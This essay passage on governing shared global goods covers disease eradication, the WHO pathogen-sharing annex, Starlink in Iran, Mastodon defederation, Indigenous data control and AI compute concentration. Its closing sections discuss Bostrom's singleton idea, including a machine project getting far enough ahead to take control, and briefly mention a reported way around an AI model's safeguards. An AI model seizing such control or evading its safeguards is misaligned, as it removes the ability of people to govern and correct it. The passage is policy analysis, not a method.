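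Eradication is the purest weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. In 1967, when the WHO intensified its campaign, smallpox was infecting more than ten million people a year in about thirty countries. Vaccinators found each case, then vaccinated everyone around the patient. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, declared it eradicated in 1980.

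Smallpox was easier to eradicate because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to see, and the vaccine kept well in the heat. The incentives were also unusually good. The campaign cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from abroad, while the United States alone had been spending more than $100 million a year on vaccinating its own people and checking travellers. Helping the countries least able to control the disease was therefore cheaper than guarding against infection from them. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication in 1958, gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and it cooperated with its American rival without any authority above them.

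The historian Paul Greenough has described how, in the last years of the smallpox campaign in India and Bangladesh, foreign epidemiologists and local teams forcibly vaccinated people who resisted. A pluriverse has no comfortable answer to such resistance, because a village that refuses vaccination is living by its own account of illness but also keeping the disease alive for everyone else. The World Health Assembly resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, but a few places remained out of reach, and in 2025 the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Covid-19 is not a realistic candidate for eradication because it also infects deer and mink.

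### Samples in exchange for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories. Companies abroad were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might never be able to afford. The dispute led to a 2011 arrangement for influenza, under which manufacturers that receive samples sign contracts promising the WHO some of their products in a pandemic. Governments have since been trying to do the same for other pathogens.

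The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the central bargain to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline and received another year. Their ninth round ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026 without a finished text, though they reported significant progress (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). Three more rounds will follow between January and March 2027.

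Under the agreement, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its output of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. It would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest to the WHO at affordable prices. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, reports these terms in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) and notes that the text would not let the WHO impose lockdowns or vaccination.

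The main dispute is over when users of this material begin to owe something in return. In December 2025, more than eighty states, mostly in Africa and other developing regions, proposed standard contracts that would bind users from the moment they got access. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the European Union and other industrialised countries replied that such contracts could slow early research and burden small firms. In September, regional blocs repeated the demand for contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026).

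Sequences are harder to control than samples because anyone can copy them. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports the objection that nobody can make an unknown user share the benefits they owe. The Africa Group's model would therefore leave samples and raw data with the countries that supplied them and give access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with several kinds of access. Both include binding contracts and an identifying code that links each sample to its sequences. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, negotiators still disagree over what a country must do when it detects a pathogen and which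 pathogens the system should cover.

Poorer countries have some leverage here because others want their pathogen samples, just as others want the Pacific states' tuna. But using it is dangerous, because a country that withholds a sample delays the vaccine its own people need, whereas a tuna state that refuses a fishing licence loses only money.

Governments of the countries where the factories are located could also hold back the promised 20 per cent. In spring 2021, during a severe wave of Covid-19, India held back exports from the main supplier of COVAX, the scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, which disrupted deliveries for months. A contract between the WHO and a company would not by itself prevent a government from doing this again.

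The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, is no longer a member of the WHO, which hosts the scheme. Its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. It also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which added a "pandemic emergency" as the highest alert level and came into force for most other countries in September 2025. American companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but their government has no obligation to let the doses leave the country.

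Both the samples and the doses would pass between states, companies and the WHO. The Zapatistas would not be a party with the power to withhold a sample, and a virus from a Yanomami patient in the Brazilian Amazon would count as Brazil's. American researchers took thousands of blood samples from the Yanomami in the 1960s and 1970s and kept them in freezers in the United States. Yanomami funeral customs require that nothing remain of a dead person's body, and the Yanomami saw the stored blood as part of their dead. Brazilian prosecutors and Yanomami leaders spent more than a decade getting the samples back, and in 2015 the Yanomami buried the first of the returned blood in the forest.

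## Information networks

Information is harder to get back than a physical object, because anyone who has seen it may have kept a copy. The Yanomami could bury their relatives' blood because it was still in a freezer. Information is also harder to keep out than a ship. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, each island decides how much outside information to let in, a rule Alexander calls preventing "memetic contamination".

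Alexander does not say how UniGov would enforce this. Somebody would have to detect the forbidden signal, decide who is to blame, block the signal and punish the sender. A dispute over satellite internet in Iran has tested each of these steps since 2023.

### Starlink in Iran

Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, connects small dishes on the ground to satellites. Under international radio rules, a dish may transmit from a country only with that government's permission. Iran has not given permission, but smugglers bring the dishes in. The Iranian government complained to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* sets out what its Radio Regulations Board decided.

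Iran told the Board that it couldn't find all the dishes because they are small and portable and the country is large and mountainous. SpaceX can find them, and the Board noted that the company had recently located and switched off more than 2,500 illegal dishes in one area.

Blame was harder to settle, since it might fall on the users, the smugglers, SpaceX, the United States (where SpaceX is based) or Norway (which had registered the satellite network with the ITU). Norway and the United States said that Iran had not provided evidence of particular dishes. In 2025 the Board concluded that there was enough evidence, and that Norway's duty to act did not depend on Iran finding each dish.

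Blocking Starlink depends on the company's cooperation. Uganda got its illegal dishes switched off in 24 hours, according to a headline in Space Intel Report. Iran has resorted to jamming, and Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink* reports an official's claim that it disrupted about 80 per cent of Starlink's traffic during unrest last winter.

No one outside Iran has been punished. In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had broken its obligations, but that the Board had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies. The United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate. In October, Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador to protest, according to Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway's inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations*.

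UniGov has an army and could do better, but it would then be enforcing Iran's censorship. Gulf News' *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran's internet-control playbook* (2026) reports that the Iranian government cut nationwide internet access during protests in 2019 and disconnected the whole network during a bloody crackdown in January 2026. In the article, a deputy minister complained that satellites were making such measures useless and added, "in the next crisis we may be forced to cut electricity."

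Iranians who hide satellite dishes take risks to receive broadcasts, so they are not victims of those broadcasts. Alexander writes that nobody may force a community to have more contact than it wants, but he doesn't say whether a community may stop a member who wants more. This matters less in the Archipelago, where members have agreed to a charter and can leave on a free flight. Where people can't easily leave, the same rule gives a government power over its own citizens.

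### The lesson no island may refuse

Alexander's design also breaks the rule. A community can have a neighbour's transmitter silenced, but it can't keep out UniGov's compulsory class, where the community's children learn about the other islands and must be given "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world".

The exception is hard to remove, because a child who has never heard of another island can't choose to go there. UniGov could teach only that other islands exist and where the embassy is. But that would not satisfy parents like those Nozick imagined, who don't want their children to hear of other places, and it would give a child little help in deciding whether to leave. For a fuller lesson, somebody has to decide what an unbrainwashed view includes. The list of communities also begins with UniGov's own capital, which Alexander calls neutral, but Christians who left because they were tired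 of a secular world would not find a secular capital neutral.

Indigenous peoples have particular reasons to distrust compulsory schooling. In 1920, Canada made school compulsory for First Nations children and sent many to residential schools, which tried to separate them from their languages and families. UniGov's class is far milder, since the children live at home and may ignore what they hear, but it rests on a similar claim, that a central government knows what every child needs to learn.

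### An archipelago of servers

Alexander thought the internet was already closer to his model than any country. He wrote that the moderators of the sites he used had more influence than American censorship law over which objectionable media he saw. Mastodon, a social network similar to X, is now a better example than he had in 2014. No single company runs it. Anyone can install the software on a server, write rules and admit members, who can follow people on other servers much as people with different email providers can write to one another. An unhappy member can move to another server and keep their followers, though their old posts stay behind.

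A server can also cut itself off from another, which users call defederation. *New Paradigms in Trust and Safety* (Lai, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compares the two servers to cities on opposite banks of a river, either of which can blow up the bridge. In 2019 most Mastodon servers cut off Gab, a network known for racist content, and some months later Gab itself gave up the connection.

In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) studied the effects of defederation, in which one server blocks another, using servers' public blocklists and about 104 million posts. They identified 214 defederations from 2021 and 2022 and followed accounts that had replied to someone on the other server before the block, 258 on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that blocked them. They matched each account with a similar one that had not been through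 a defederation, then compared the two groups over the 91 days before and after.

| Accounts | Median posts in the week before | Median posts in the week after |
|---|---|---|
| On blocked servers | 18.5 | 13 |
| Their matches | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| On blocking servers | 17 | 13 |
| Their matches | 15 | 13 |

Weekly counts are noisy, but the pattern held over the whole period. On blocked servers, the typical account's total fell by 135.5 posts, compared with 18 for matched accounts. On blocking servers, it fell by 54.5 posts, almost the same as the 53.5 for matched accounts. Colglazier and his colleagues also used software to estimate how likely each post was to drive others out of a conversation, and found no detectable change on either group of servers.

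Blocking therefore seems to protect a community without reforming its neighbours, which is all that Alexander's rule requires. A threat to block is also believable, unlike a threat to abandon a climate agreement, because a blocking server appears to lose little. But the study provides less evidence about the worst servers, because it left out accounts that went through defederations on more than one day. Having little to lose also makes it easy for servers to block unfairly. When one server blocks another, all the members of the blocked server lose their followers on the blocking server, including members who never broke a rule.

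When a small network disconnects from a larger one, its users lose more of the people they can reach than the larger network's users do. When Meta announced that it would connect its network Threads to Mastodon and similar services, more than 800 servers promised to block it. Threads had 300 million users and the other services about 14 million. If all the other services blocked Threads, their users would lose 96 per cent of the people they could reach, while Threads users would lose 4 per cent. Moderators face the same problem within Mastodon. In a study of blocklists, two moderators said they wanted to block mastodon.social, the largest server, because they thought it was poorly moderated, but that doing so would cut off too many people.

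*On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues, 2026) tracks 5,413 servers from August 2023 to July 2024, about 932 of which blocked others. Individual servers came and went as both blockers and blocked, but the overall pattern of blocks and connections stayed stable with no central authority. The paper's conclusion that the network isolates servers that violate norms is too generous, because 4,848 servers, about 90 per cent of the sample, appeared on at least one blocklist, and they can hardly all be offenders. In simulations, news spread more easily from the blocking minority to the rest than the other way round.

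The servers also differ less in their rules than an archipelago's islands are supposed to. For *Federating Governance* (2026), Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers, a third of them in languages other than English. Servers of every size focused their rules on harassment, hate speech and illegal content. The sample leaves out servers that publish no rules, which may be the ones that disagree most.

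### What the servers still share

Volunteer moderators can't inspect thousands of other servers, so many rely on blocklists that others have compiled. Of the 1,807 servers that Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, only 364 published the list of servers they block, and 169 of those gave reasons. The study also covered five widely used shared lists, whose makers rarely reveal which servers' decisions they draw on. The makers of two of these lists acknowledge a bias towards English-language sources or the perspectives of richer countries.

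One popular list includes any server that appears on at least 15 of 27 chosen blocklists. If each of the 27 independently had a 10 per cent chance of blocking an innocent server, the chance that at least 15 would do so would be less than one in a hundred million. If they copied one another, it could be as high as 10 per cent. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth because the list's maker keeps the 27 sources private. A moderator whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed feared that people would mass-report accounts from marginalised groups, as they do on the big platforms.

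Communities on federated social media depend on one another to keep out images of child abuse. When a member follows someone on another server, the member's own server usually stores copies of that person's pictures, so a crime in one community can leave illegal files on another's computers. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* reported 112 matches with known abuse material in two days of searching.

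IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, ran a shared scanner for eight servers. IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) describes how the scanner compared a digital fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied mainly by child-protection organisations. It checked 1.86 million files, and the staff reported 80 of them. IFTAS also knew of people who uploaded such images to a server and then reported the server to get its administrator into trouble with the police.

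Administrators consistently told IFTAS that detecting this material was their greatest need, according to IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*. Its planned budget, including the scanner, was $1.2 million, or about $130 for each of roughly 9,000 Mastodon servers. IFTAS had no committed funding and, as on the dark lane, nobody could make the people who wanted the service pay for it. It closed the scanner and most of its other services, including a tool that applied shared blocklists automatically, though it released that tool's code (IFTAS, 2025).

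The German government's Sovereign Tech Agency is giving the Mastodon team €614,000, partly for shared blocklists that servers can subscribe to and for software that detects illegal content, according to Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026). Every Mastodon server also relies on that team to fix its software. Mastodon's *Trunk Tidbits July 2026* (2026) urged administrators to install fixes for several security holes, one of them severe. Fourteen people contributed code that month.

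### The layers underneath

Communities cannot easily replace some of the systems that servers depend on, such as the naming system, which translates a web address into the number of a computer. ICANN, a nonprofit in California, coordinates the naming system, and the American government supervised that work until 2016. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to shut off Russia's .ru addresses. ICANN refused because it saw its job as keeping the system running for everyone. Its narrow mandate worked much as the Substack essay on urgent coordination would recommend, though to Ukraine's disadvantage.

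Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. Telecoms companies own most of them, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon own a growing share. Coastal governments license the landing points, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to punish their ships for breaking cables deliberately or through negligence. After a volcano broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, most Tongans had little or no internet for five weeks. A remote island can have too little contact with the outside world, whereas Alexander worried about communities that get too much.

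The largest platforms follow their owners' rules, subject to the law wherever they have staff, money or customers. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge blocked X across the country after it refused to suspend accounts and appoint a legal representative, and set fines for people who got around the block. Starlink at first refused to block X for its Brazilian customers but complied within days. Brazil had frozen the company's bank accounts, a form of pressure that Iran can't apply.

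After Brazil banned X in 2024, about 7 per cent of the 4,021 Brazilian academics studied in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) moved to Bluesky within 30 days, compared with 0.37 per cent of academics across the whole network. The ban also changed where some people in other countries talked to each other, as foreign academics who followed several Brazilians were more likely to move than those who followed none.

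### What a national firewall can filter

A country that wants to filter the internet can make foreign websites block content or block it at its own border. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep people in France from accessing online auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Within months Yahoo had banned most such items from its auctions everywhere, so a rule for France changed what Americans could buy. If every community could make foreign websites follow its rules, websites would have a reason to apply the strictest rule to everyone.

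Filtering at the border can harm outsiders too. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube at home, but accidentally told networks abroad to send YouTube's traffic to Pakistan, and the site went down for much of the world for about two hours. Colglazier and colleagues note that people outside China contributed less to the Chinese-language Wikipedia when China blocked it. The economists Michael Zhang and Feng Zhu estimated the drop at about 43 per cent and attributed it to the loss of readers.

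A firewall that is only moderately hard to get past can keep most people from reading foreign news by leaving them uninterested in it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free tools for getting past China's firewall. Nearly half never used them, and the rest hardly looked at blocked foreign news. When the researchers paid students for answering quizzes about such news, many kept reading it after the payments stopped, and their political views changed. These results give UniGov's compulsory class some support, since people might not read a leaflet about the other islands.

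Filters work best on exact copies of known files. The IFTAS scanner found about four such files in every 100,000. At that rate, a filter that judged the meaning of each file and wrongly flagged one innocent file in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms for every four correct ones. A community that bans media that objectify women needs a filter that judges meaning, because no database lists all such media. It must either accept many mistakes or block whole sites, including their harmless material. Filters also cannot control what visitors say in person.

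### Controlling what leaves

Alexander's rule covers only what enters a community, but Indigenous advocates of data sovereignty also claim a right to control what leaves. Under the FAIR principles, which scientists published in 2016, researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance added the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. "Authority to control" means that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands and knowledge, no matter who collected the data.

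The reason for collective control is that one person's consent may not cover everyone the data affect. A person who gives a DNA sample also reveals something about relatives who never agreed. In the 1990s members of the Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood for what they understood to be research on diabetes. Researchers at Arizona State University also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration work contradicted the Havasupai account of their origin in the canyon. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the remaining blood, but the papers stayed in print.

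Collective control also has drawbacks. Leaders who decide what information may leave a community can also silence a member who wants to publicise abuse, and Iran's rulers likewise say that they act for the community. Withholding a language archive from a company differs from forbidding members to speak to outsiders, but "authority to control" doesn't by itself distinguish the two. Data such as the genetic sequence of a new virus may also be worth more to others when people share them.

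Keeping information inside a network is a weakest-link good, since one leak is enough to release it. By default, Mastodon 5.0 tells the main AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay out, according to Root.cz's *Mastodon 5.0 mění ovládání, vzhled i nástroje pro správce*. Administrators can change the setting, and a crawler can ignore it. A post is also copied to every server where its author has followers, and each server has its own setting.

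In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and kept them from outside companies, under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained, by the company's count, on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori. By then anyone could download the model, and removing the audio's influence would have required retraining the model without it and persuading everyone to delete the old copies.

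## Powerful AI infrastructure

Very few organisations could build one of today's most powerful AI models. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in data centres that can draw as much power as a city. The finished model then affects people everywhere, who use it, compete with it for work and suffer when somebody misuses it. If its developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. A few companies and governments therefore decide what to build, and communities that want nothing to do with AI live with the results. Reflective particles in the stratosphere would create the same two problems, but nobody has yet spread them on a scale that matters.

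### Who owns the computing power?

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break the question of control into three parts: whose territory a data centre stands on, which country's company runs it, and which country's company designed its chips. They examined nine leading cloud providers, which rent out computing power and hold about 70 per cent of the world market. These companies had 225 clusters of data centres, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The ownership figures in the last column come from TechRepublic's *Global Divide*, which describes the same research:

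| Place | AI clusters on its territory | AI clusters its companies run anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (companies from all of Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | not counted |

The census left out smaller local providers, so other countries control somewhat more than the table suggests. But American companies run at least 61 of these clusters outside the United States, where American law can reach them through their owners. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value, and notes that a country does not necessarily control the data centres built on its territory. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, factories in Taiwan make nearly all of Nvidia's, and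 only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

The largest AI data centres belong to a handful of American firms. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and building permits. The 86 sites in its *AI data centers* held about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. New Carlisle in Indiana has the most electrical capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego uses on average. Amazon runs the site for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 946 megawatts of capacity but more computing power.

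China is short of chips rather than electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2 but 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because Nvidia's newest chips do more work than Huawei's with the same electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the difference at about 2.5 times, citing the analysts SemiAnalysis. The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of the fast memory these chips need as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and that Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much computing with each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these estimates put Huawei's output of computing capacity at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

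In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger, though the company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026). UniGov would need soldiers to put out a coal fire on a defiant island, but a letter to one company was enough to change what people could do in every country. Most of those people had no vote in the government that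 sent it.

Governments that worry about AI companies can buy "sovereign AI" products from those same companies. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they give buyers more domestic control over data and computing. But the buyers "remain structurally dependent" on the sellers, according to a passage that CIO Dive quotes.

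### How long does a lead last?

So far AI looks easy to govern, because a few chip designers, factories and data centres supply everyone. Publishing a model's weights removes much of this advantage, because governments can do little to stop a file from crossing their borders once thousands of people have downloaded it. The political scientist Stephen Krasner called a government's ability to regulate what crosses its borders interdependence sovereignty, a term that *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies to flows of data.

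Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how quickly this happens. For each important open-weight model, he found the day when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

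These figures understate the lead of the richest companies. Their unreleased models may have reached the same scores earlier, as Raschka notes, and few people who download the largest open models can run them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup for it that uses 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the leading closed model, which scored about 63 on the same index. A criminal with a single good computer is therefore well over four months behind, unlike a government or large company that can run the largest open models.

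The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that attackers were combining software that companies buy or download to test their own defences with cheap open models, or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. Some organisations lost services and others suffered break-ins. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that the attackers exploited familiar kinds of weakness, such as easily guessed passwords, but found in minutes what might have gone unnoticed for years.

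The rise also coincided with the release of free testing programs that run by themselves, so open weights are only part of the cause, and banning open weights would have left the illegal resellers in business. But a company can cut off a customer it catches hacking, and nobody can do that to a hacker who runs a model on their own machines. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the centre has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the centre expects AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

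### What a community without AI could still avoid

Amish church districts in North America decide which technologies their members may use, judging each by its effect on family and community life. An island in Alexander's Archipelago could treat AI the same way. It could have people rather than machines teach its children, judge its disputes and care for its sick, and it could refuse to host a data centre. These are the things that matter most to many people who dislike AI, and a border protects them quite well.

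Such a border protects less against what other people do with AI. An Amish family with no computer may still need a hospital that hackers have shut down. The furniture they sell competes with furniture from automated factories. A stranger can circulate a forged video of their bishop that they will never see. Someone who used AI to help design a pathogen would endanger them as much as anyone else.

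They still have some defences without AI, though. The cyber security centre mostly advises measures that need no AI, such as updating devices, limiting administrator access and keeping backups. A place with few connected machines also has fewer targets to protect, just as American Samoa had few ships to quarantine in 1918. But the advice works against today's attacks, and the community has no say in what the next models will be able to do. If its neighbours use AI to build weapons, it may have to choose between adopting AI itself and depending on an ally that has.

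### The vulnerable world and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this worry into a general argument in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

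His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Anyone could set off a nuclear explosion without plutonium or enriched uranium, by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly ban glass, metal and electricity, and some of the millions of angry or deluded people would use the method.

Bostrom also describes dangers that don't depend on fanatics. Two great powers might each find that they could win a war only by striking first, or a technology might tempt millions of people into acts that each do a little harm, as burning coal does. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and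 small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve the worst coordination problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives.

He considers four remedies. Halting technological development altogether looks impossible to him, though slowing the most dangerous parts may help. Changing people's motives would not be enough, since a few people with unchanged motives could still cause a disaster. This leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance.

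The policing would have to be so strong because small individual risks add up. If a million people had the means to cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one of them would do it within the year would be 63 per cent. If the police stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the yearly risk would fall to about 1 per cent, but the risk over a century would still be about 63 per cent. Bostrom illustrates what near-perfect prevention might look like with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review whatever it flags. He estimates that it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

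A world with both remedies would be close to what Bostrom called a singleton in a 2006 article. He defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could permit much local variety. UniGov, which has the only army, is roughly a singleton within the Archipelago. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that a singleton could also form if the first project to build a machine far more capable than people gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it from taking control. Whether a lead of a few months could be enough depends on how quickly AI improves once it does most of the research on its successors.

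### A ruler with no outside

Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, but that other reasons may outweigh it, and he does not conclude that anyone should build the panopticon. The opposing reasons he lists include that a world government would be a "single point of failure" and that a tyrant could take over a system of total surveillance and use it.

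The economist Bryan Caplan examined the second danger in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan thinks that totalitarian governments have fallen or softened partly because new leaders lost the founders' zeal, and partly because people could see that others lived better abroad. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting for a thousand or more. His explanation also provides an argument for the archipelago and the pluriverse that doesn't depend on taste, because people in separate communities can see from one another that life could be different.

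The earlier arithmetic also applies to the panopticon itself. If it cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe to 1 per cent but has a 1 per cent yearly chance of falling permanently to a tyrant, the chance of either disaster within a century is about 87 per cent. In the example of the twenty communities, even a captured authority left everybody better off as long as it did not demand too much. That is much less reassuring here, because a government that watches everyone can stop people from organising against its demands.

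Many communities would lose what they want to preserve even under a benevolent guardian. For example, the peoples who avoid contact in the Amazon could not wear monitoring tags and remain isolated. Nozick's framework leaves communities alone as long as they don't invade one another, but if one person working at home can start an invasion, the authority has to monitor every home.

How much oversight AI requires depends on the hardware that dangerous models need. If the danger lies in training the most powerful models, inspectors can watch a few hundred data centres and the chip factories without watching people. This would be like the nuclear agency's task, and easier than a climate authority's. If the danger lies in a copied model that runs on a cheap machine, AI is closer to Bostrom's sheets of glass. Today one of the most powerful models becomes a published file within months, and people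 then find ways to run it on less hardware. Modest inspection works only on models whose owners have not yet released the weights, so inspectors have to act early.

### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

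Many rivals want to slow down but don't, because each is in the position of the twenty communities under one sky. A company that slows alone gives up its place and its income, and the others build the same model a little later. The companies therefore have a reason to ask for a rule that binds all of them.

In November Amodei proposed rules for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

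The wait is close to the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trails. The two periods aren't directly comparable, since Raschka compares public models and Amodei's wait concerns work inside a company. But if only American companies had to wait, they could lose, with each generation of models, much of the lead their customers can see. Supporters can answer that China's chip shortage makes the real lead longer. That answer is strongest while export controls last, so a cautious domestic rule would depend on a hostile policy toward China.

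The plan drew criticism from two sides. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that established companies would write rules that suit them and burden newcomers. People worried about safety doubted Anthropic's sincerity. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. In October, Politico had published a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Sacks's and the advocates' complaints are compatible, since a rule can be too weak to prevent a disaster and still costly enough to keep out small competitors.

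An American law would also be subject only to American voters and courts. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that would bind more countries. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the common estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to a site that inspectors monitor.

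The two limits fit together. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so 16 of them running flat out would take about a year to reach 10²⁴. The Horinger data centre could do it in under two hours. Hidden clusters below the threshold would therefore be too slow to matter much with today's methods. But researchers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing, so the draft also prohibits some research. Inspectors would then have to monitor scientists' research as well as chips, which takes the treaty a step towards the panopticon. The draft acknowledges that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

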